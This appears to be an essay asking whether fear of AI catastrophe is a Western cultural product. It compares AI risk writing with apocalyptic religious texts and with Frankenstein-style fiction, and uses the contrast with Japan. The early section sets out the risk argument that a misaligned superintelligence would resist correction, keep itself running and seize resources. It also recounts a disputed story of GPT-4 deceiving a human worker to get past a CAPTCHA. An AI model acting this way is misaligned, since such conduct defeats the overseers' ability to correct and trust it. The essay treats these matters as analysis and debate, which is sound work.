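# Is the fear of AI catastrophe a product of Western culture?

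## The claim and the risk argument it is aimed at

The fear of AI catastrophe is the fear that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity or permanently end human control of the future. Philosophers, computer scientists and heads of AI companies have voiced it. According to the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, about 350 people in technology, including Bill Gates, signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other writers reply that the fear is a product of Western culture and often add that people elsewhere do not share it.

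This reply has religious, literary and Silicon Valley versions. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot (2026) argues that the warnings follow the plot of Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, a comparison the religion scholar Robert Geraci developed in 2008. An article in Philosophy Now traces the fear of killer robots to the age of *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about a creature that turns on its maker, and contrasts it with Japan's Shinto and Buddhist heritage. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story on everyone else.

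The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that such warnings feel "remote and distinctly Western" to many in China. Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a more immediate worry in Beijing that people will use AI to tear society apart before any machine goes rogue.

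### The risk argument

Suppose engineers build a system far better than any human at planning, persuading and writing software, but its goal differs from the one they intended. Whatever that goal is, the system will usually do better at it if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more money, machines and energy. So it has a reason to resist correction and to take resources, including those people need to live. If it is capable enough, people will not be able to stop it.

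The risk argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anybody. Billy Stratton, a professor of English at the University of Denver, notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2014 warnings did not rest on evil intent either. Hawking worried about a system that would be extremely good at reaching goals that were not ours. In the standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system built to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, including people, because nobody gave it a reason to stop.

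A system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks is a superintelligence. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. It comes in degrees, and most cases of it would threaten nobody's life. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The second half of that definition matters, since it covers a world in which people live on but never again have a say in what happens to them. (Two of the argument's steps also have names, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.)

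The argument is conditional and includes no date or probability. When Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent, he added his own judgement of how soon such systems will arrive and how far their goals will be from the intended ones. Culture might have shaped that number, how urgently people repeat it, or the red-eyed robots in newspaper illustrations without affecting the argument itself. Critics who call the fear cultural do not always make clear which of these they mean.

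### Four claims in one

"It's a Western fear" can mean at least four things. The origin claim is that the idea of AI catastrophe first arose in Western culture, which is a question for historians. The distribution claim is that the people who fear AI catastrophe are mainly in Western cultures, which a pollster could check.

The explanation claim goes further: people hold the fear because of their culture and not because of reasons or evidence. Amanda Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) comes close to this. Its summary line is that our tales of AI scheming for survival and resources "say more about us than they do about language models". Gefter opens with a story that made a studio audience gasp when the historian Yuval Noah Harari told it on American television. In his telling, OpenAI's model GPT-4 hired a human worker online and tricked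 him into solving a visual puzzle meant to keep robots out. Gefter calls the story wildly misleading and points to the transcripts of the experiment. This is decent evidence that a frightening story can exaggerate the facts. It is much weaker evidence about people who worry because of the argument above, which can be understood without Harari's story.

The last claim, the debunking claim, is that the fear's cultural origin is a reason to reject it or trust it less. Thelot reaches this claim quickly, arguing that the prophesied AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones, and so the warnings matter less for policy and more as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

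Getting from the first step to the second takes much more argument. Two stories can share a plot without one having come from the other. Thelot's outline of an apocalyptic story, which runs from a corrupt world through prophecy and tribulation to a final utopia, is also broad enough to cover an asteroid that scientists work out how to divert at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, so the outline can fit real dangers as well as imaginary ones, and a good fit doesn't show whether a danger is real.

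It is quite possible to accept the resemblance and stop there. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, did so at a British debate covered in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026). She compared the Rapture, the belief that God will lift chosen people to heaven at the end of the world, with the hope of uploading human minds to computers. But the issue for her was how people describe the dangers of AI, and not whether AI is dangerous. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, answered that religious language is no ground for brushing the dangers aside. (The ones he had in mind, in warfare, healthcare and education, are mostly nearer to hand than superintelligence.)

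Germ theory, the theory that microbes cause infectious diseases, shows that the first claim can be true when the last is false. Louis Pasteur in France and Robert Koch in Germany did much of the work to establish it in the second half of the nineteenth century. A sceptic in 1880 could have called it a European idea that mostly Europeans and Americans believed, and would have been roughly right on both points, but neither point affected whether microbes make people ill. In 1897 Shiga Kiyoshi, working in Japan in a tradition that had come from Europe, found in his patients the bacterium that was causing an outbreak of dysentery there.

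Phrenology, the doctrine that skull shape indicates character, came out of Vienna around 1800 and is false. Germ theory also came from Europe and is true, so an idea's origin alone can't settle whether it is correct. Both theories were settled by testing; Koch, for example, could grow a microbe and infect an animal with it. Nobody can yet run an equivalent test on a superintelligence, so the case for AI risk relies more on argument and on people's judgement about which arguments are plausible. A cultural bias could affect that judgement without anyone noticing.

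The middle steps are no more reliable. An idea can arise in one place and spread everywhere, so a fear that began in the West need not be concentrated there. The fear might be most common in the countries that build the most advanced AI because people there know more about it, so its distribution doesn't show that culture explains it. The step from explanation to debunking is the most defensible. If people would be frightened whether or not the danger were real, the number of frightened people is no evidence of danger. But the risk argument would still need an answer on its merits.

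### What would count for and against each claim

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. In the table, "diffusion" means that an idea spread from one place to another rather than being invented separately in each.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | The earliest warnings all come from Western authors, and later warnings elsewhere show signs of diffusion from them | An equally early warning from outside the West, by someone who did not get the idea from Western sources |
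| Distribution | The same poll question about AI catastrophe finds much worry in Western countries and little elsewhere | Worry is as common outside the West, or differs as much between Western countries as between the West and the rest |
| Explanation | Worry follows people's religion, films or social circle and hardly moves with new facts; the argument fails without a premise that only Western tradition supplies | People of different cultures come to the worry by the same reasoning; worry moves with evidence about AI systems; the argument works without such a premise |
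| Debunking | The culture would have produced the fear whether or not the risk were real, and no support independent of that culture remains | The argument, or the behaviour of actual AI systems, supports the fear whatever its origin |

Some evidence that looks relevant fits none of these categories very well. A government's official position may not reflect its citizens' views, and people can be uneasy about having a robot at home without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

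China shows how easily these claims are confused. Thorbecke reports that China rebuffed the September warnings as fearmongering, which seems to support the distribution claim. Yet Western essays on AI safety have been well received in Chinese technology media, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a sombre essay on the risks of AI in January 2026, the WeChat account AI Era posted a faithful, rather excited summary the next day. People who read these essays don't necessarily believe them, so this doesn't refute the distribution claim, though it does make "remote" look too simple. It is consistent with the origin claim, since a Chinese summary of a Californian essay is an example of an idea spreading from the West.

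### Who counts as Western

None of these tests has a definite result until someone defines "Western", and the word's meaning has kept changing. The French philosopher Auguste Comte was the first to develop an explicit idea of "the West" as a social and political unit, according to Georgios Varouxakis in *The Godfather of “Occidentality”*. His later book, discussed in The South First's *Trump-ite world or not, there was never any West*, dates the term's emergence to the 1820s, when people used it mainly to distinguish Europe from Russia. Some later users included Japan but doubted whether Germany belonged, according to The Spectator Australia's *The concept of ‘the West’ seems to mean anything you like* (2025). Counting Japan as Western would be a problem for anyone whose case rests on a contrast between the West and Japan.

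In *There is No Such Thing as Western Civilisation* (The Guardian, 2017), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah lists some of the places "the West" has been contrasted with: Asia for Rudyard Kipling, the Soviet side of the iron curtain in the cold war, and more recently the global south.

Writers on AI also use "Western" in different senses, usually without saying so. Joi Ito, in MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, wonders whether the fear of being overthrown by the oppressed is "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian". Jan Krikke, in Asia Times, traces the fear of AI to European philosophy of mind since Descartes. Noema's *Uncanny Valets* blames a Western cult of individual competition, then asks in brackets whether "Anglo-American" might be the better word. Ball's target is narrower still, the technology companies of Silicon Valley. So "Western" may mean Judeo-Christian,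 European, English-speaking or Californian.

The differences between these meanings of "Western" matter most for borderline cases. Karel Čapek, the Prague playwright whose *R.U.R.* of 1920 introduced the word "robot", was European and came from a Christian country, but he wrote in Czech and had no connection to California. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem is in a similar position, except that he spent much of his career east of the Iron Curtain. Russia has a long Christian history, but it is also the country that the word "West" was first used to exclude. Jewish sources fall outside the Christian meaning but inside the "Judeo-Christian" one, and not all of them are European. Scholars compiled the Babylonian Talmud, for example, in what is now Iraq.

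Islam causes a different problem for the claim. Thelot notes that most recorded predictions of the end of the world have links to the Abrahamic religions, Judaism, Christianity and Islam. If belief in a last judgement prepares people to fear superintelligence, the fear should come as easily in Cairo or Jakarta as in Boston, yet hardly anyone who calls it Western is thinking of Cairo or Jakarta.

The other half of the contrast is just as loosely defined. In an interview with Louis Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Singler objects that people set a rational "so-called 'West'" against the animism of other cultures (the belief that spirits can inhabit objects, places and tools). She says they describe that animism in very general terms and ignore the West's own.

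The label "Western" is so loose that people can easily count Čapek as a Westerner when they want an early source for the fear, then forget him when they blame Silicon Valley. Each version of the claim should therefore keep to one meaning of "the West". In the religious version, it means a culture defined by its scriptures. In the literary version, it means a culture defined by the books and films people grew up with, and in the Silicon Valley version, a few thousand people in and around one industry. Under these definitions, Čapek's early warning, written in Czech, supports a European origin but counts against a Californian one.

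## Comparing AI forecasts with religious texts about the end of the world

The religious version of the claim rests mainly on comparing writing about AI with texts that everyone agrees are apocalyptic. Scholars work out what those texts share, then look for the same features in the writing about AI. Apocalypticism is the belief that the present world will soon end and a new one will replace it. Eschatology is religious teaching about the final events of history.

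Comparing AI forecasts with religious texts is a good way to find similarities, but the scholar chooses which features to compare after reading both and decides how close a match must be. A similarity also doesn't show how it arose. A modern author may have borrowed from the Bible, absorbed its ideas from the surrounding culture without noticing, or reached similar ideas independently.

### Geraci's case

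*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly one, and expect to receive purified bodies fit to live in it. The paper found all three in popular science books on robotics that promise a machine-made new world and escape from the body, and called such writing Apocalyptic AI. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) traced the alienation to dualism, the division of reality into two opposed parts.

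Geraci's main modern examples are Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His ancient sources are 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, which are Jewish visions that most Bibles leave out, along with the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation.

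The dualism in the ancient texts is between good and evil, and God is about to win. Moravec and Kurzweil instead contrast the valuable mind with the body, which they think holds it back because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of a person's death.

This leads to alienation in both the religious texts and the AI forecasts. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch were written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, and both ask why God lets the wicked prosper while his own people suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil see biology as the oppressor, because they think a mind made of protein will never reason as well or last as long as a machine could.

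Revelation and the robotics books both then describe a new world that is certain to arrive. In Revelation, God makes a new heaven and a new earth where nobody dies or mourns. In the robotics books, the new world comes through evolution, as machine intelligence grows exponentially until the Singularity, the point at which it very rapidly overtakes human intelligence. Kurzweil derives this from what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, and Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also discusses, suggests that it may be inherent in the laws of physics. The machines then spread through space and turn its "dumb" matter into thinking matter. Moravec also expects robots to give people a life of ease on Earth before anyone leaves biology behind, which roughly parallels Christ's thousand-year reign before the new creation in Revelation.

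Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the dead would rise imperishable, and in 2 Baruch the righteous take on the splendour of angels. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to upload copies of their minds into machines and to live as long as those copies do. They believe a person is a pattern rather than a particular body. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a dead person would be that person again, so their future also includes a resurrection.

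For these two writers, Geraci's case is strong. The features are specific and come as a set, and a forecast of faster computers has no need to raise the dead. There is some evidence of borrowing too. In the podcast episode *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, from Hunger for Wholeness, Geraci says that Moravec, who was not a Christian, filled *Robot* with biblical allusions and probably did so on purpose. (Moravec never discussed it with him. When Geraci asked for a conversation, he replied that he was too busy making it happen.)

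Some of the similarities are weaker than they look. "Dualism" can describe both a war between good and evil and a contrast between software and flesh, but the two are different. Paul expected a better body, whereas Kurzweil thinks that a virtual one will often be enough. Geraci also grants that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity, though he thinks the source of the wish for it is clear in hindsight. Explaining ideas in hindsight is normal in history, but it means that the comparison has never been tested by a prediction.

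His evidence about readers is mixed. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. Yet many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Most contributors to a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum thought it was a long way off or impossible. All this evidence dates from before 2011 and concerns a hope about AI rather than the fear of catastrophe.

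### From the optimists to the pessimists

Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that the apocalyptic story about AI is "a deeply, profoundly hopeful story", which matters for anyone who uses his work to explain a fear. The ancient texts were hopeful too. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, they gave Jews and Christians encouragement in times of hardship or persecution. Moravec's view was far from the risk argument, since he expected antisocial software to sell poorly and manufacturers to stop making it.

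A few of the writers Geraci discusses are grimmer. Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* is subtitled *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis foresaw a terrible war over whether to build godlike machines, though he also thought their arrival would be morally good. Geraci's article places the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote one of the period's best-known warnings in 2000, among critics who find this kind of religiosity dangerous to human life.

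So the pattern needs a new test on people who actually warn of catastrophe, such as Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares.

| Feature | Ancient Jewish and Christian texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Bostrom and Yudkowsky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dualism | Good against evil | Mind against body | None needed; the machine is not evil |
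| Alienation | The wicked rule and the good suffer | Bodies are slow and mortal | No part of the warning, though both men would like to end ageing |
| Threshold | God intervenes | The Singularity | Someone builds a superintelligence |
| Urgency | The end is near | Within decades | High, but with no firm date |
| Certainty | God has settled the outcome | Evolution or physical law guarantees it | People can avert it |
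| New world | The kingdom of God | A universe that thinks | Possible, if alignment succeeds |
| New bodies | For the righteous | For people who upload | Possible later; no part of the warning |
| Moral judgement | God rewards the good and punishes the wicked | None | None; the good die with everyone else |
| Promised salvation | For the faithful | For people who upload | For nobody |

The last column contains some real matches. Bostrom dwells on the immense number of good lives that people could have across the galaxies if they got superintelligence right. Yudkowsky has ties to the optimists, since he co-founded an institute in 2000 to speed AI up and only later concluded that it would probably be lethal. But the matching features are as broad as Thelot's outline, and a warning about an asteroid would have them too.

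AI forecasts leave out the central part of a religious apocalypse, the judgement that separates the good from the wicked and saves the faithful. Yudkowsky and Soares also think governments could prevent the catastrophe by agreeing to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas no government could prevent the Last Judgement.

A defender of the comparison could reply that the Bible also describes disasters that people can avert. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. That story does resemble Yudkowsky's warnings more than Revelation does. But if an unconditional forecast counts as a match with Revelation and a conditional one as a match with Jonah, it is hard to imagine a warning that wouldn't match one or the other.

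*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, a CDAMM reference article, defines its subject as the belief that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. This definition is so broad that it makes every forecast of extinction by AI millenarian, wherever its author got the idea.

*The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI researchers with climate scientists and with evangelical Christians who expect the world to end soon. It suggests that implicit religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to rate the danger of AI too high relative to climate change. This is possible, but climate warnings also resemble religious stories about the end of the world, and measurements of temperature and carbon dioxide distinguish them from predictions of the Rapture. The resemblance is at most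 a reason to check whether Ord's ranking goes beyond his evidence.

Religion News Service suggests a psychological parallel. Some believers find talk of the end reassuring because they see it as a sign of God's power and believe they are on his side. The philosopher Jerry Walls has described the "certain grim satisfaction" of some Christians when events seem to confirm their predictions. People who promote AI while warning that it might kill everyone may feel something similar, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. This explanation is plausible for an executive selling AI but fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he wants nobody to build such a product.

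### Singler and the debate with Croft

Singler traces both the hope and the fear in AI eschatology to anxiety. In her account, people who dream of leaving the body behind are unhappy with human life as it is, and people who dread AI imagine future pain. She studied the hopeful side at a conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. For the fearful side, she looked at LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded.

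Singler's best example of religious structure in a fear of AI comes from LessWrong. In 2010 a user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish everyone who knew it could exist but did not help create it. It might even simulate the dead to torment them. Roko's basilisk, as the scenario is known, has a judge, a commandment and a hell, which the warnings in the table lack. Some LessWrong members said it reminded them of Sunday school, and Singler compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

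Roko's basilisk shows that a religious pattern can appear among people who call themselves rationalists and are mostly not religious. But it is poor evidence about the main warning of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk, which he said had caused some readers psychological damage, and the argument for AI risk doesn't use it. In that argument, the machine doesn't treat people differently according to whether they helped create it.

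Singler put her view to a wider audience in the debate with Croft. The Korea Daily covered the debate on 30 November 2026, but it dates from the alarm over AI in September. Bowring (2026), in *RMC Briefing*, posted the event for Britain's Religion Media Centre on 24 September, with a note about warnings that AI could kill off humanity within the decade. Singler said in the debate that the stories of a machine that escapes control and of a superintelligence that transforms people both have the structure of religious narratives that people have repeated for centuries. She added that talk of AI imagines destruction and then a new order built on the ruins.

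The idea of an apocalypse that brings a new order fits some technology investors well. Singler pointed to Peter Thiel as someone who blends religion with AI, and to a mindset that treats regulation and environmental worries only as obstacles to progress. The idea fits Yudkowsky badly, since his forecast leaves no humans to enjoy a new order. Peacock (2026), in *Religion news 25 September 2026*, summarized part of the day's news as a link between religious ideas of the apocalypse and resistance to AI's acceleration. If people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down both use apocalyptic imagery, the imagery can't by itself explain why anyone is afraid.

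She argues, more usefully, that prophecies of doom were never only predictions, because prophets also used them to criticise how people were living. A story about a murderous AI can likewise be a moral warning about the people who build and use such systems. On this reading, the story's religious form is no reason to dismiss it, and a listener can take the criticism seriously without deciding how likely extinction is.

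Croft's reply drew on his time in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. He said that political leaders had failed to take warnings about AI seriously for a decade, and that frequent changes of government had made it hard to keep parliament's attention on them. He added that the pace of progress had surprised even AI companies, which had to keep revising their forecasts.

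He is right that describing a danger in religious language does not make it less real, but the harms he named are already happening, so they are weak evidence that extinction is likely. The revised forecasts don't settle much either, because in the 1840s the followers of the American preacher William Miller also revised their date for Christ's return when the first one passed. The important difference is that the AI companies changed their forecasts in response to new evidence, while Miller's followers changed theirs only because the date had passed.

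### Perfection, omnipotence and extinction

Moynihan is a historian of ideas who has been a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he calls the general resemblance between AI forecasts and apocalypse trite, and adds that many cultures have such patterns of thought. He looks for more specifically Christian parallels.

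One is the idea of perfection. In Greek, the word for "perfect" is closely related to the word for "end", and another relative means "to die". The Neoplatonists, philosophers of late antiquity, taught that a mind becomes perfect by losing everything that makes it separate and limited. Christian thinkers then applied this to history as a whole, which they saw as the perfecting of mind. Its completion would leave little that anyone would recognise as human.

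According to Moynihan, Europeans have been divided about this prospect ever since. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals, tried to reach it sooner by abandoning morality. In the twentieth century the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected the ascent of intelligence to require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan sees the same division today between accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and people who want to make it safe.

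The other parallel is omnipotence. Some medieval theologians objected that a perfectly rational universe would limit God's freedom, and they began to imagine what an all-powerful being might do if nothing restrained it. They distinguished how God has chosen to act, within morality and natural law, from everything God could do. Moynihan compares this distinction to the one between an aligned and an unaligned superintelligence, and God's unrestrained power to Bostrom's paperclip maker.

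The machine in the AI risk argument differs from an omnipotent God in an important way, which weakens the comparison. The machine is dangerous because it has limits. It needs energy, materials and time, and people are using some of them. An omnipotent God lacks nothing, so he has no reason to take anything from anyone.

The parallel is not purely Western, either. Moynihan traces the worry about omnipotence to the Ashʿarites, a school of Islamic theology that began in what is now Iraq, and only later to Christian friars such as William of Ockham. His examples of words that join perfection to extinction include the Sanskrit *nirvana* and the Arabic *fana*. (He groups them all as Indo-European, which Arabic is not.)

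Moynihan also argued in a 2020 book that the idea of human extinction is modern and quite distinct from religious apocalypse, which limits how far AI forecasts can be compared with religious texts. In his account, an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe because justice is finally done and history turns out to have had a purpose. Extinction would instead end that order, since the universe would continue without the only creatures known to care about right and wrong.

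He still holds that view, but he now thinks religious habits can distort it, and he suspects he gave in to them himself at the end of the book. His main example is the expectation that an aligned AI will give a final, optimal answer to every human problem, which people should then lock in forever. He compares this to the Christian hope of a thousand years of happiness after ordinary history ends. The clearest religious influence he finds among people who worry about AI is therefore in their hopes, which they could give up without worrying any less.

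An older dispute between two German philosophers underlies this comparison. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress is a secular form of Christian eschatology. In his view, modern people claimed to have broken with religious dogma but took from the Church their picture of history as moving towards a goal. If he was right, belief in progress is illegitimate because it has no foundation of its own.

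Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea used to answer an old question. Christianity had taught people to expect an answer to the question of where history was going. As centuries passed and the world did not end, people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves through discoveries and inventions. They stretched this modest idea too far when they used it to answer the old question and began to talk of history's final purpose. Blumenberg blamed Christianity for this because it had led people to expect an answer.

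A follower of Löwith would treat the fear of superintelligence as a secular version of the Last Judgement, and would expect nothing to remain of it without the theology. A follower of Blumenberg would look for a core claim supported by its own evidence, and then for places where someone has stretched it to meet a religious need. Blumenberg's approach suits this case better, because the claim that a capable machine with the wrong goal would resist correction does not depend on any view of where history is going. The claim that the next few years will decide the fate of the cosmos might depend on such a view, so it deserves closer scrutiny.

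Moynihan gives the example of Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote mournfully about the eventual death of the universe. Moynihan attributes this sorrow to a disappointed religious expectation that whatever is valuable must last for ever. But physicists had worked out from thermodynamics that the universe would run down, and Russell's feelings had no bearing on whether they were right.

### The end of the world in other religions

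If apocalypse were peculiar to Judaism and Christianity, a close match with it would at least be a clue to where the fear came from. Geraci's comparison could not settle this, because he looked only at those two religions and, as a contrast, Japan. Geraci himself wrote in 2010 that nobody knew how the religions of India might affect robotics there. (He has since done research in India, and Syed Mustafa Ali has criticised his account for leaving out race and colonialism.)

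Islam has nearly every feature on the ancient side of the table. In the Qur'an, the sun goes dark, the mountains move, the dead rise, and God judges each person down to an atom's weight of good or evil. Only God knows when this will happen. The Qur'an also contains a close parallel to the scenario in which a dangerous AI escapes from a sealed computer. A ruler called Dhu al-Qarnayn shuts the destructive peoples Gog and Magog behind a wall of iron and molten copper, and warns that it will hold only until God levels it.

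Zoroastrianism, the ancient religion of Iran, teaches that a good god and an evil spirit are fighting over the world, and that the fight will end. In the *Bundahishn*, a Zoroastrian account of creation and the last days, a saviour raises the dead and everyone walks through a river of molten metal. The metal feels like warm milk to the righteous and burns away the sins of the wicked. Then evil is gone and people live for ever on a perfected earth. Historians disagree about how much Jewish writers took from Persia, partly because the *Bundahishn* reached its present form only around the ninth century CE. Either way, the complete pattern of dualism, a final battle, new bodies and a new world exists outside the Bible.

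Hindu texts describe destruction on a larger scale and much further in the future. The *Vishnu Purana* describes four ages of decline, and the present one, the Kali age, is the worst. When it ends, Kalki, a form of the god Vishnu, destroys the wicked, and a new golden age begins. Fire and flood consume the worlds at the end of a much longer cycle, after which creation starts again. By the traditional reckoning, the Kali age began in 3102 BCE and lasts 432,000 years, so more than 420,000 years remain.

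One early Buddhist discourse, the *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta*, is closer to a modern warning. A king fails to help the poor, poverty leads to theft, theft leads to weapons and killing, and human lives grow shorter until people live for only ten years. Then for seven days they see one another as wild animals and slaughter each other. A few hide in forests and mountains, then come out, embrace, and resolve to stop killing. Life slowly improves, and in the distant future the next Buddha, Maitreya, appears. People cause the disaster themselves, with no god to bring it about or judge them, and the survivors recover by changing how they behave.

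Buddhists have sometimes placed the end in their own time rather than the distant future, so urgency and a longing for a new world are not unique to Judaism and Christianity. Many in medieval Japan believed that the last and most corrupt age of the Buddha's teaching had begun in 1052. In fourteenth-century China, some of the Red Turban rebels who helped bring down the Yuan dynasty preached that Maitreya was about to arrive.

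A narrower version of the religious claim survives this test. In the Hindu and Buddhist texts, worlds end and begin again, whereas Zoroastrians, Jews, Christians and Muslims expect history to end once. An existential catastrophe is by definition permanent, so someone who grew up with the idea of one final ending might find it easier to believe in. But people can also learn from science that some losses are permanent. In 1796 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier argued from fossil bones that whole species, including the mammoth, had died out, and a reader of any faith can follow his evidence.

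The opposing argument is that the important difference between traditions is how they picture powerful beings. Monotheists think of supreme power as a single will that nobody can resist, so a superior machine looks to them like a rival god. People who believe in many spirits and gods, none of them all-powerful, may see a new kind of mind as one more being to live alongside. Geraci's material on Japan gives this argument some support. In Shinto, *kami*, or spiritual power, can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests sometimes held ceremonies when factories installed their first robots.

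This may well explain why some people feel at ease with robots, but it does not hold for traditions with many gods in general. In the *Bhagavata Purana*, a Hindu text, the god Shiva grants the demon Vrika the power to kill anyone whose head he touches. Vrika at once tries it on Shiva, who has to run until Vishnu tricks the demon into touching his own head. In the Babylonian poem *Atrahasis*, written down more than a thousand years before 2 Baruch, the danger is to the whole human race. The gods create people to dig their canals, but people multiply and their noise keeps the god Enlil awake. He sends plague, famine and finally a flood to get rid of them because of the noise, not because they have sinned.

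*Atrahasis* is also relevant to the hope that many powers would keep each other in check. The assembled gods go along with Enlil's flood, and people survive only because one god, Enki, warns a man to build a boat. With nobody left to bring offerings, the gods soon go hungry and regret the flood. A machine that could run its own power stations would not depend on people in this way.

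## Stories and folk religion: the Frankenstein argument and the case of Japan

The literary version of the claim is easier to believe than the religious one, because nearly everyone who worries about AI has heard of Frankenstein, while few have read 2 Baruch. Supporters of the literary version only have to show that people absorbed a plot from books and films they enjoyed. They don't have to explain how ancient theology survived among atheists.

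The Frankenstein argument traces the fear of AI to a Jewish and Christian taboo on making life, which only God may do. In this account, the taboo gave rise to the legend of the golem, a clay man whom a rabbi brings to life, and later to *Frankenstein*. So many writers then copied Mary Shelley that readers came to expect any artificial being to turn on its maker, which the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the Frankenstein complex. Films such as *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity, spread this expectation to a mass audience, which now fears AI as a result.

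### From the taboo to the cinema

*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) gives a clear account of the supposed taboo. The Bible forbids idols and teaches that God created man in his own image, so anyone who builds a machine in man's image would be taking over God's role. The paper also cites an Arab journalist who called the creation of robots a "God-crushing act". Some believers clearly would object to a humanlike robot, but an Arab journalist's remark is odd evidence for an argument about the West.

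One of the oldest Jewish stories about an artificial man contains no such taboo. In the Babylonian Talmud, the scholar Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. The man can't answer when Zeira speaks to him, so Zeira returns him to dust. The passage treats Rava's feat as a sign of what a righteous person can do, and the man harms nobody. The danger entered the legend much later. In Jacob Grimm's 1808 version, the golem grows a little every day until its maker can no longer reach the word on its forehead that keeps it alive. The maker tricks it into bending down and rubs out a letter, and the falling clay crushes him.

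Some scholars have suggested that Shelley knew Grimm's version, but the evidence is circumstantial. Her acknowledged sources include the Greek myth in her subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, and John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, which she quotes on her title page. Christianity therefore did play a part, as did science. *Digital People* (Perkowitz, 2004) notes the influence of eighteenth-century studies of electricity. *Homo Artificialis* (Smith, 2014) treats golems, automata, robots and androids as one long history of fascination and terror, but a recurring theme does not prove that one story borrowed from another.

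Asimov, whose part in the chain is well documented, was one of the most widely read writers of robot stories in English, and he spent decades arguing against the fear. He was tired of magazine stories in which robots destroyed their makers, so he wrote about robots whose engineers had built in three laws, the first of which forbids harming a human. His complaint is good evidence that the plot was common in America by about 1940.

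The link between Shelley and *The Terminator* is mostly an assumption. MacDorman and his co-authors list the film among many that echo the robot revolt in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. The director, James Cameron, said the idea came from a nightmare about a metal figure rising out of a fire. After a legal dispute, the credits acknowledged the works of Harlan Ellison, who had written about a soldier from the future for 1960s television.

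There is some survey evidence on the last link, from films to public fear. In *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 335 people in Britain and Japan where their impressions of humanoid robots came from. Among those who answered, 57 per cent in Britain and 68 per cent in Japan named only fiction. So many people get their picture of robots from fiction, apparently no less in Japan than in Britain. The question wasn't about whether the fiction had frightened them, or about extinction. Stories can also inspire enthusiasm. According to Perkowitz, many people who build artificial beings owe their passion to the robots and androids they met in fiction as children.

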